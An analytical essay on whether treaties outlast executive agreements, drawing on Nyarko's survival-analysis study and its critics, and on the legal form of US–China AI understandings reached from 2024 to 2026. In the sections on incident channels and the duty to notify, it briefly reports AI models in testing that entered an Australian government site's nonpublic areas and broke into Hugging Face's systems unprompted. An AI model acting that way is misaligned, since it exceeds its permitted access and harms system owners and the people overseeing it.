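Most of the agreements were still in force when the study ended, so their full lifetimes are unknown. An agreement signed in 2010 might last 50 years, but the data cover only its first two years. Survival analysis, a method common in medical research, uses what is known about each case up to the last observation.

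Suppose a researcher follows ten executive agreements. Two end in their fifth year. Three others are recent, and the study stops before they reach their tenth year. Of the remaining five, one ends in its tenth year.

| Year of the agreement | Still under observation | Ended that year | Rate of ending | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 80% × 80% = 64% |

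The estimated chance that an agreement ends within ten years is therefore 36 percent. Dividing three endings by ten agreements would give 30 percent, which is too low because the three recent agreements might also end by their tenth year.

Nyarko's main method, the Cox model, compares rates of ending, also called hazards. It assumes that

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*βx*),

where *h*(*t*) is an agreement's hazard at age *t*, *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard at that age, *x* is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, and *β* measures the difference between them. The full model adds similar terms for the controls. If *β* is −1.2, a treaty's hazard at any age is about 30 percent of a similar executive agreement's. In the example, each 20 percent rate would fall to about 6 percent, and the chance of ending within ten years would fall from 36 percent to about 12 percent.

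The headline figures of 50 and 15 percent probably overstate the chances of ending, because they appear to be cumulative hazards, which are sums of the rates of ending over time. In the example, the cumulative hazard is 20 + 20 = 40 percent, but the true chance is 36 percent. An earlier draft of Nyarko's study also gives 40 and 14 percent, almost exactly the chances that cumulative hazards of 0.5 and 0.15 imply. On those figures, a typical executive agreement was still nearly three times as likely to end as a similar treaty. "Typical" here means a defense agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan, because defense, Mexico and Reagan were the most common values in the data.

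### Which executive agreements the result covers

In a summary for general readers, also titled *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko presents the result as a comparison between treaties and congressional-executive agreements. But *Treaties in Force* does not distinguish congressional-executive agreements from sole executive agreements, so the estimate for executive agreements covers both. Earlier studies found that sole executive agreements made up only 5 to 6 percent of all agreements.

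Nyarko tested whether sole executive agreements were causing the result by assuming that the shortest-lived agreements, up to a tenth of the total, were all of this type and removing them. Treaties still lasted longer than the remaining agreements. This supports the finding that treaties outlast congressional-executive agreements, but it does not measure how long sole executive agreements last.

The hotline memorandum of 1963 and the naval agreement of 1972 predate the data. Later sole executive agreements, such as the 2008 hotline agreement, fall within the study's years, but Nyarko gives no separate estimate for them. The data cover only binding agreements, which excludes political commitments such as the Iran deal, and they also omit secret agreements. The study therefore does not show that an accord like the hotline memorandum would have lasted longer as a treaty.

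The result may not apply to every congressional-executive agreement. Cohen reports Nyarko's finding that agreements Congress approves after signature may last about as long as treaties. Agreements the president makes under permission Congress gave in advance, which are far more common, end sooner. Congress approved the 1972 Interim Agreement on missiles after Nixon signed it, so it belongs to the group that may last about as long as treaties.

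### Treaties as a signal of commitment

Nyarko's preferred explanation comes from the political scientist Lisa Martin. A foreign government cannot be sure whether an American president means to keep a promise. Winning the votes of two-thirds of the Senate takes time and concessions, so a president who expects to abandon the agreement soon has less reason to try. A president who wins those votes therefore gives the other government some evidence of serious intent.

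Choosing a treaty signals commitment only if the extra effort is neither too small nor too large. Suppose the other government's trust is worth 10 units to a president who will keep the agreement and 4 to one who will not. If a treaty takes 6 more units of effort than an executive agreement, only the committed president will choose it. If it took 2 more, both would choose a treaty, and if it took 12 more, neither would, so the other government could not tell them apart by their choice.

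If this account is right, the difference in durability should be larger when Senate support is harder to get. In the earlier draft, Nyarko estimated *β* separately for agreements that presidents signed when their Senate support was weak and when it was strong. The estimates were −1.315 and −1.171, so treaties ended at about 27 percent of the rate of executive agreements when support was weak and 31 percent when it was strong. The gap between the two estimates is in the predicted direction but small. Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary because the president's party usually held between 45 and 55 seats and always needed votes from the other party.

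The two forms could also carry different meanings by convention. Nyarko compares a treaty to a child's "pinky promise". Linking fingers takes no effort, but if children keep pinky promises more often than ordinary ones, their friends learn to trust pinky promises more. Presidents who reserve treaties for lasting commitments could similarly lead other countries to expect treaties to last.

Oona Hathaway argued in 2008 that treaties are less reliable than congressional-executive agreements, because presidents can leave them more easily and because some need a further act of Congress before courts can enforce them. Nyarko's result is evidence against the prediction that treaties therefore end sooner on average. It does not refute her legal argument, since a treaty can stay on the list for decades without that further act.

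Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, doubts that foreign governments usually know which form the United States will use before they commit themselves. Swaine, a law professor, also rejects three examples that scholars often cite of foreign governments insisting on a Senate vote:

- For SALT II, the Senate insisted on a treaty. The Soviet Union objected only to putting some commitments in a separate, short-term protocol.
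- For the 2002 agreement on strategic weapons, Russia wanted a binding agreement, but American senators demanded that it be a treaty.
- The Philippines did want both countries' senates to consider an agreement on American bases. The United States resisted a vote in its own Senate, and the Philippine Senate rejected the agreement.

These corrections weaken the signaling account, particularly for arms control. If senators forced a president to submit a treaty, the submission is weak evidence of the president's own intentions. The eventual vote may still reassure a foreign government by showing that many senators support the agreement.

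### Agreements that end on schedule

Koremenos, a political scientist who studies the design of agreements, objects in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) that Nyarko did not control for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. An agreement can leave the list because it expired on the planned date or had done its job. Koremenos compares this to a patient who stops visiting the hospital because a broken limb has healed.

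The United States made four short food aid agreements with Taiwan in the 1950s and 1960s. The governments changed the products and quantities each time to suit supply and demand, and cooperation continued from one agreement to the next. Under Nyarko's method, a similar series after 1982 would look like several breakdowns.

Short terms can also make stronger obligations possible. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas, which Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in and growing African producers wanted to change. Both groups could accept the quotas because the fixed term let them renegotiate later, as they did in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent between the first and last agreements. The United States joined the 1962 agreement as a treaty. Koremenos contrasts it with the convention against racial discrimination, a treaty of indefinite duration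 that arguably required less change in American behavior.

Koremenos's data suggest that planned duration could explain part of Nyarko's result. In a random sample of 234 international agreements, more than half had a fixed term. The United States took part in 76 of the 234, and among these, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term and to deal with subjects where costs and benefits could change unpredictably. The differences were statistically significant despite the small sample.

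Nyarko argues that a short term can reflect doubts about whether a government will keep its word. That is possible, but Swaine points out that no one knows how often such doubts explain an expiry date, or which party had them. If doubt leads governments to choose both a short term and an executive agreement, making the same agreement a treaty would not necessarily prolong it.

Koremenos does not repeat Nyarko's analysis with planned duration added, so its effect on the estimated difference between the two forms is unknown. That difference might shrink or disappear. Still, planned duration is too important to leave out, and the headline estimate should not be read as the chance that the United States will break an agreement.

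### What the State Department's list leaves out

Swaine raises a wider objection to using the list as a measure of reliability. An agreement can disappear from the list because the other country left, or because both governments replaced it with a better one. Other agreements, which Swaine calls "zombie pacts", stay on the list after they have stopped mattering. An agreement can also stay on the list while a government violates it for years.

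Applying the same method to accords in other years, as well as those Nyarko covered, shows how far the list can differ from events.

| Accord | Legal form | What happened | How the method would record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Congressional-executive agreement | Expired on schedule in 1977; presidents respected its limits until 1986 | Ended after 5 years |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Executive agreement | No review meeting on public record since 2021 | Still in force |
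| INF Treaty, 1987 | Treaty | US withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violations | In force throughout the study |
| START, 1991 | Treaty | Expired on schedule in 2009 | Ended |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Political commitment | US left in 2018 | Not counted |

The method would count START as a failure, although it lasted its full term. It would count the INF Treaty as a success because the data stop seven years before the American withdrawal. These mistakes do not all favor treaties, so they do not prove that Nyarko's result is wrong. But they make it a weak guide for an arms control negotiator, who would want to know whether the other government will comply and whether the next president will withdraw.

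Nyarko used the State Department's list for practical reasons. Compliance is hard to define, and a breach of a tax agreement is hard to compare with a breach of a nuclear one, but anyone can check when an agreement left the list. The result is therefore best read literally, as a finding that treaties stay on the list longer than executive agreements do.

### Why presidents choose one form over the other

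Treaties might also last longer because presidents and senators use them for agreements that would last anyway. Swaine suggests that presidents may occasionally choose a treaty when they are fairly confident of approval, and that senators sometimes demand one. Either may sometimes want a treaty for an agreement with large expected benefits or drawbacks, and such agreements may tend to last longer. By contrast, officials can easily renegotiate congressional-executive agreements under old statutes without a new vote, so they have less reason to make each one permanent.

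The Senate's vote also limits which treaties Nyarko could study. A treaty enters the data only after two-thirds of the voting senators have supported it and the president has ratified it, so the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected, does not count as a treaty that failed to last. Executive agreements do not need a two-thirds vote, so as a group they probably include more that could not have won one. A fair comparison would include only executive agreements that could have.

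*Senate Treatment of Select International Agreements, 2013–2018*, the third response to Nyarko, describes such choices from inside Congress, drawing on Taylor's more than five years as counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Cohen observes that, of three prominent agreements Taylor discusses, the Obama administration sent the Senate only the convention on the rights of people with disabilities. The Senate did not approve it, although its supporters said it restated existing American law. The administration joined the Paris climate agreement by executive agreement and made the Iran deal a political commitment. Cohen suggests that presidents may risk a Senate vote when ratification is a lower priority and act alone when time matters, in which case a treaty would signal less commitment.

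Ladha makes a related argument about arms control, that domestic politics determines the legal form of an accord. Ladha's best evidence is the Interim Agreement, which the Nixon administration expected Senator Henry Jackson to oppose if it were a treaty. START is also consistent with this argument. The United States ratified it about 14 months after signing it, under a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, and a Democratic Congress, the combination that the analyst Joe Cirincione had found most favorable to arms control.

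But several of Ladha's cases show that content matters as well. The Proliferation Security Initiative of 2003 is a political commitment to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related equipment, and 97 countries supported it by September 2010. Ladha explains that a treaty would have been too slow because each country would have had to ratify it, a reason that has little to do with American politics. Ladha also argues that New START had to be a treaty because it let Russian inspectors into sensitive American sites. That reason also concerns content, but inspections don't always require a treaty. The 1986 Stockholm accord provided for them without being legally binding.

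Ladha also counts only one executive agreement in the history of arms control, the Interim Agreement, because the analysis covers congressional-executive agreements but not those that presidents make alone. Including the hotline and the naval rules would have weakened the thesis. Presidents made those agreements without the Senate in both good and bad political conditions, mainly because the accords did not limit weapons.

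Nyarko's comparison has the same problem whether politics or content determines an agreement's form. Form and durability would be correlated even if form had no effect. Broad domestic support can lead a president to choose a treaty and also discourage later presidents from leaving it. Light obligations can make an executive agreement both possible and easy to keep.

### What comparison would isolate the effect of form

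The problem is worse for the accords in this history than for Nyarko's sample. The hotlines, notification systems and naval rules were all executive agreements, while the binding limits on American weapons went to the Senate or to both houses of Congress. No hotline treaty exists to compare with the 1963 memorandum, and no president has made a lasting limit on American nuclear weapons by sole executive agreement. Because the form of these accords almost always follows their subject, statistics cannot separate the effects of the two.

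Nyarko's subject controls do not solve this. One of the 38 categories, "Weapons", combines nuclear risk reduction with nuclear test limits and chemical weapons. An agreement to exchange launch notices could therefore fall in the same category as a treaty that bans a whole class of weapons.

The legal status of a few accords changed while their limits stayed the same, which allows narrower comparisons. The United States and the Soviet Union said they would keep to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit before the treaty entered into force, and to the Interim Agreement's limits after that agreement expired. But these comparisons test the effect of legal force rather than of a Senate vote, because a binding executive agreement would have created the same obligation.

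The ideal test would be an experiment that no government would agree to. Presidents would negotiate many agreements that they could lawfully make in either form, and a coin toss would decide whether each one went to the Senate. The toss would have to come after signing, when the text was final, so that the choice of form could not change the terms. Researchers would also have to follow the agreements the Senate rejected, since dropping them would bring back the filter in Nyarko's data.

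The nearest practical substitute would be to compare pairs of agreements, one a treaty and the other not, with the same partner, subject and planned duration, similar rules on monitoring and withdrawal, and similar support in Congress. Researchers would record why each agreement ended and count American withdrawals separately from expiry, replacement and withdrawal by the other side. They would also need to measure compliance while each agreement was in force.

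Support in Congress would be the hardest factor to match, because senators rarely vote on executive agreements. If a court ruling or statute required treaties for agreements that presidents had been making alone, researchers could compare agreements from just before and just after the change. Presidents would then be using treaties because of the new rule, rather than because of their own commitment or the Senate's enthusiasm. Nyarko suggests that law already influences the choice in extradition, where presidents use treaties because they are unsure whether courts would let them surrender a person under an executive agreement.

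## The US–China understandings on AI, 2024 to 2026

All four understandings that the United States and China have reached on AI appear to be political commitments, which Nyarko's study leaves out. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November 2026, according to the American side, they agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions. The Senate did not vote on any of these, and neither government appears to have published a signed text.

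### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The meeting stalled, according to the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The US had sent technical experts while China had sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

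Six months later, in Lima, Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander do not consider this a formal agreement. They argue that each government already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, so the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay in China Focus that was a runner-up in the journal's annual contest, also describes the statement as brief and nonbinding.

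Like the 1991 pledges to withdraw short-range nuclear weapons, the 2024 statement was made through announcements. But the pledges committed each government to moving weapons, while the statement required no change from either. An outsider would also find it very hard to check who or what makes a decision inside another country's nuclear command.

It also leaves considerable room for AI. A human could keep the final decision while relying on software to detect an attack or recommend a response. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes that the two governments agree on more detailed limits and bring in Britain, France and Russia. His views appear in the 2026 newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

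### The Beijing summit and the delayed talks

The governments held no further formal talks on AI risks for more than two years. MacCarthy and Schonander date the change to April 7, 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that it would not release the model publicly.

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. On May 19 Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a narrower purpose, a "protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a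 similar difference in accounts of the whole summit, which Washington presented as a set of deals and Beijing presented as agreement on a doctrine.

Bessent expected the AI talks to start within four to eight weeks. By July officials were planning them for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two sides discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend of September 19, about 18 weeks after the summit (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The talks needed no Senate vote or other domestic approval, so the delay must have come from the governments themselves, as most of the wait for the 1972 naval agreement did.

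Experts disagreed about what the dialogue should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, modestly, American AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted technical experts to meet regularly to discuss how to test models and reduce their risks, with neither side making concessions. Their version is easier for a president to start and sustain because it requires nothing that Congress controls, but it would do little to restrain a government that did not already want to be careful.

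### Two versions of the September agreement

On September 21 Trump had not yet decided whether to approve an AI "hotline" with China, according to *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026). Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit two days later. On September 25 *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement", although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand.

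Late that night the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that included the dialogue and the channel. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list the next day, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), with AI as the seventh item. A news article, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes the AI passages from both documents.

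| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
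| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two passages match so closely that officials probably worked from a shared draft. The main difference is the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use his term, but the Chinese ministry used "AI" throughout. The difference matters only if the two terms mean different things. "Superintelligence" usually refers to systems that far exceed human abilities, so an official who read the American version literally might think the channel did not cover accidents with less capable systems.

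American officials also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

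### The incident channel and the 1963 hotline

Some commentators compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The 1963 hotline accord was only three paragraphs and an annex, but it settled much more than the US and China have announced about the AI channel.

| Question | 1963 memorandum and annex | AI channel, from public statements to early December 2026 |
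|---|---|---|
| Where are the terms? | In one signed text | In separate statements by each government |
| When should a government use it? | In an emergency, which the text does not define | For an AI incident, which neither government has defined |
| Who runs each end? | Each government, on its own territory | Not announced |
| Who receives a message? | The head of government, promptly | Not announced |
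| What equipment does it use? | Teleprinters on a specified cable route, with a radio backup | Not announced |
| How do the parties secure it? | Each side supplies key tapes for its own messages | Not announced |
| What language does it use? | The sender's, with the recipient translating | Not announced |
| Who pays? | Each side pays for a specified part | Not announced |
| Must it always be working? | Yes | Not announced |
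| Must anyone send a warning? | No | Bessent expects prompt warnings, but neither government has published a duty to send them |
| What must the recipient do? | Nothing beyond delivering the message | Not announced |

The hotline could work without a definition of an emergency or a duty to reply because it connected heads of government, who could judge when to write and act on what they read. An AI incident channel probably needs clearer instructions, because the first person to notice that a system has gone wrong is likely to be an engineer or a junior official, who needs to know which events to report and to whom.

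The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 is therefore a better model than the hotline. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union named the events that required notice, such as an accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. American negotiators seem to have wanted a threshold for AI too. Stan reported that before the September summit they proposed an alert system for incidents that amounted to national security threats, but neither government's announcement included that threshold.

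EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions an incident that shows why AI alerts are difficult to arrange. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The model was American, the website belonged to a third country, and a private company controlled the exercise. Neither Washington nor Beijing has explained whether Washington should warn Beijing about such an incident, or how Washington would learn of it in time. The United States and the Soviet Union could more easily promise notice of nuclear accidents in 1971 because they owned the weapons.

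A warning also has to be believable. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, has raised the same danger. A message explaining that a cyberattack came from a malfunctioning system could prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. The recipient would need some way to check the explanation, perhaps using technical records that the sender had agreed in advance to share. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation might begin with sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even that.

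China is also unlikely to accept criteria that Washington writes alone. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, supports exchanging incident reports and methods for testing models, but argues that China would not accept a passive role in a framework that the United States defined.

When the White House announced the AI channel on September 25, 2026, it left most of the details for later. The 1963 hotline memorandum came at the end of a negotiation, so the announcement is more fairly compared with the American proposal of December 1962, which took 190 days to become a signed text. The AI channel would match that pace if the two governments completed its terms by April 3, 2027. The hotline opened 71 days after the memorandum was signed. On November 12, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two governments were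 still developing the AI channel, and by December 5, 71 days after the announcement, neither appeared to have said that it was working.

### The November understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on basic safety measures. The Chinese ministry's account provides little support for this. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the ministry recorded Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but described no specific mechanism the leaders had agreed on.

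The most specific claim came from Bessent. In a television interview the next day, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the understanding in three ways:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions";
- no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

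The first version covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of target. The other two cover only major actions, and Bessent did not explain what makes an action major. All three are also weaker in one respect than the 2024 Lima statement, in which the presidents affirmed human *control* over the use of nuclear weapons. A person could be "involved" in an operation merely by approving a plan that software had written and would carry out.

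Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out. The public evidence for it comes mainly from the US side, through Treasury Secretary Bessent, who does not direct the armed forces. Xi's general support for human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but it does not show that China accepted a rule for military operations. A written text, even a nonbinding one, would at least clarify which of the three versions the leaders meant.

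### Trump's rejection of global rules

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi, by contrast, had called for shared international rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July.

Trump's position is compatible with the understandings he has reached with Xi. A dialogue and a warning channel between two countries do not create an international regulator, and they leave American companies free to build what they like. Kratsios made the same distinction in September when he supported diplomacy but rejected a "globalist scheme of control".

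The position limits how far the talks can go while Trump is president. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. Exchanging methods fits Trump's policy, but a mandatory common standard for companies in both countries might not. The Chinese government probably hopes that work with the United States will support wider rules, so the two sides may come to want different things from the dialogue.

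### Legal status and reporting to Congress

All four understandings are most reasonably read as political commitments, not binding agreements. The lack of a signature does not prove this, because governments can make binding agreements orally if they intend to be bound. But nothing in the public record suggests that either government had that intention in any of the four cases. Neither appears to have set terms for entry into force or termination, and they mostly promised to talk, to build something later or to follow a general principle. The governments could still write a binding text for the incident channel, which the president could probably conclude alone, as Kennedy did with the hotline.

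The administration does not appear to have announced reporting any of the 2026 understandings to Congress. A channel meant to keep an AI accident from causing a crisis with China seems significant enough for the revised Case Act to require a report. But the State Department has 120 days after a commitment takes effect to publish the text. Even if that period began on September 25, when the channel was only a plan, it would run until January 23, 2027, so the department may already have reported the September understanding to Congress without publishing it.

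The understanding on military decisions is more likely to fall outside the law's reporting rules. It could be exempt if the leaders made it only in conversation, or if the Defense Department carries it out under its own authorities. Congress would then know about a rule for the use of American forces mainly from Bessent's television interview.

### The November dialogue and the military memorandum

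The governments had promised another exchange on AI in November. According to EconoTimes, they had announced no date as of November 17. By December 5, neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue had taken place. They may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. But a conversation between presidents could not have replaced the detailed work the channel needs from technical experts.

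The September summit also produced a plan for a military accord. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Chinese analyst Wang Zichen described the plans for military dialogue and crisis management as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders. Neither military appears to have announced a signing by early December, but the two sides remained in contact and held their annual maritime safety talks in Shanghai in November.

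The Chinese ministry did not connect the memorandum to AI, but the two could overlap. If an autonomous weapon malfunctioned near the other side's forces, a commander might need the military line more than a channel run by civilian officials. The governments have not said which to use in that case.

The name "memorandum of understanding" does not show whether the document will be binding. The 1963 hotline accord had the same name and was an executive agreement. If the new memorandum is a political commitment between defense ministries, it will probably be exempt from reporting to Congress. It could also share the weakness Winkler saw in earlier military accords with China, which committed only the Chinese defense ministry.

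### Reliance on the president

Because the incident channel did not need a Senate vote, Trump could approve it within days of the September talks. He or a successor could abandon it just as quickly, without giving notice or finding that China had broken its commitments.

An arrangement of this kind can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Neither government withdrew from the AI talks after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, but about 28 months passed before they met again. The change of president in January 2025 explains only part of the gap, because Biden was still in office for its first eight months.

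The new arrangements remain in place after one early strain. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The summit went ahead, and Bessent said afterward that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military decisions.

Trade could be a harder test. Bessent has led both the tariff negotiations and the work on the incident channel, and the September talks on AI took place during trade consultations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where they will probably have to settle the future of a tariff truce that expires in January. If they fail, the same officials will have to handle a renewed trade dispute while still deciding what counts as an AI incident.

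## Which legal form stronger AI accords would need

The understandings that Trump and Xi reached in 2026 require nothing of the companies that build advanced AI, but most proposals for stronger accords do. In the nuclear accords, the US government promised to limit its own use of missiles, ships and test sites. In an AI accord, it would often have to make promises about what OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would do, and a president needs authority from Congress to give a private company most kinds of orders.

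The table compares four possible accords, from least to most demanding. No court has ruled on an accord of this kind, so the entries are based on general rules of US law. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time.

| Accord | Legal forms open to the United States | Law needed to bind developers | Votes in Congress | Where opponents could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Political commitment, sole executive agreement, or a more formal route | None | None | Spending bills; a later president |
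| Duty to notify the other side of serious incidents | The same, for incidents the government knows about | A law requiring companies to report incidents, unless existing powers are enough | None for the promise; both houses for a reporting law, with 60 senators to end debate | Filibuster or veto of the reporting law; lawsuits over existing powers |
| Common testing rules for frontier models | Political commitment if tests stay voluntary; congressional-executive agreement or treaty if they are mandatory | A law that requires tests and lets an agency enforce them | Both houses, with 60 senators to end debate; also 67 senators for a treaty | Committees, filibuster or veto; 34 senators if it is a treaty |
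| Verified cap or pause on training | Congressional-executive agreement or treaty | Laws on training, chips, inspections and penalties | The same as for mandatory testing | The same places, then funding fights and constitutional lawsuits |

### Why a treaty would not be enough on its own

A treaty that prohibited training AI models above a certain size would bind the United States if two-thirds of the Senate approved it, but it might not give any court or agency power over a company that ignored it. American courts enforce some treaties directly, but many take effect inside the country only when Congress passes a law to carry them out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president's order cannot take the place of such a law.

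The Chemical Weapons Convention needed both Senate consent and a law to carry it out. The Senate consented in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, but Congress did not pass the law that opened American chemical plants to inspectors and set penalties until October 1998. The United States was a party to the convention for most of the time in between.

A training cap in treaty form would need the votes of 67 senators, if all 100 vote, and then an ordinary law. A bill needs only a majority in each house to pass, but ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can block it. If the president vetoes it, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override.

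With a congressional-executive agreement, one act of Congress could approve the accord, set penalties and choose the agency to enforce them. For AI, combining these steps may be a bigger advantage than the lower threshold in the Senate, because the House would have to vote on domestic rules in any case.

A sole executive agreement would be the weakest legal basis for a cap on AI training runs. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who tried to stop private training runs relying only on an agreement with China would probably lose a similar case.

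### An incident channel and a duty to notify

A president could turn the September 2026 incident channel into a binding agreement without Congress, as Kennedy did with the hotline. Even critics of AI agreements accept such a channel. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, advises the government to talk to China without signing anything. It favors crisis channels and voluntary norms because they do not constrain American developers, and it praises the Cold War hotline. But American and Soviet diplomats signed the hotline memorandum, which bound both governments without limiting either one's weapons. The hotline therefore supports R Street's preference for communication better than its advice against signing.

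A duty to warn China of serious incidents would also fit an executive agreement, on the model of the 1971 accord on nuclear accidents. But the government may not know about an incident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of the startup Hugging Face during testing without being instructed to, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. If the US had already promised China prompt notice of such events, it would have depended on OpenAI to report this one.

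Existing law might give a president some power to demand reports. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their training and safety tests to the government. Critics questioned whether the act gave him that power, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new statute would be legally more secure, but its drafters would have to define a serious incident, set a deadline and decide what officials may pass on. Companies would have good reason to resist sending China the details of a weakness they had not yet fixed. Congress could require a full report to the US government and allow a much shorter notice to China.

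### Common testing rules

On September 23, 2026, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on frontier AI. Their letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, called for standards for developing and testing models, human control over autonomous systems, and technical ways to verify the terms. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that the senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. They compared negotiating with China to the nuclear talks with the Soviet Union, which had produced ways to verify compliance. They did not want the United States to wait for a deal with China before strengthening its own safeguards.

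"Formal" has no fixed meaning in American law, so a congressional-executive agreement would meet the senators' request as well as a treaty would. A pair of press statements like those of September 25 would not meet it, because the senators wanted terms that each side could check.

The United States does not yet have mandatory testing rules that it could offer to align with China's. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). Developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access (Asia Society, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience in testing these models but cannot stop a release. In early August the administration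 said it had finished the testing framework but did not disclose its contents, although Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Fortune (2026)).

The executive already has some power over finished models. Asia Society describes a recent order that used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. But the power to restrict who uses a model is different from the power to require tests before anyone uses it. Five Democratic senators wrote in August that a rigorous process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They were writing about domestic policy, but such a statute would also let a president promise China that American developers would run the tests.
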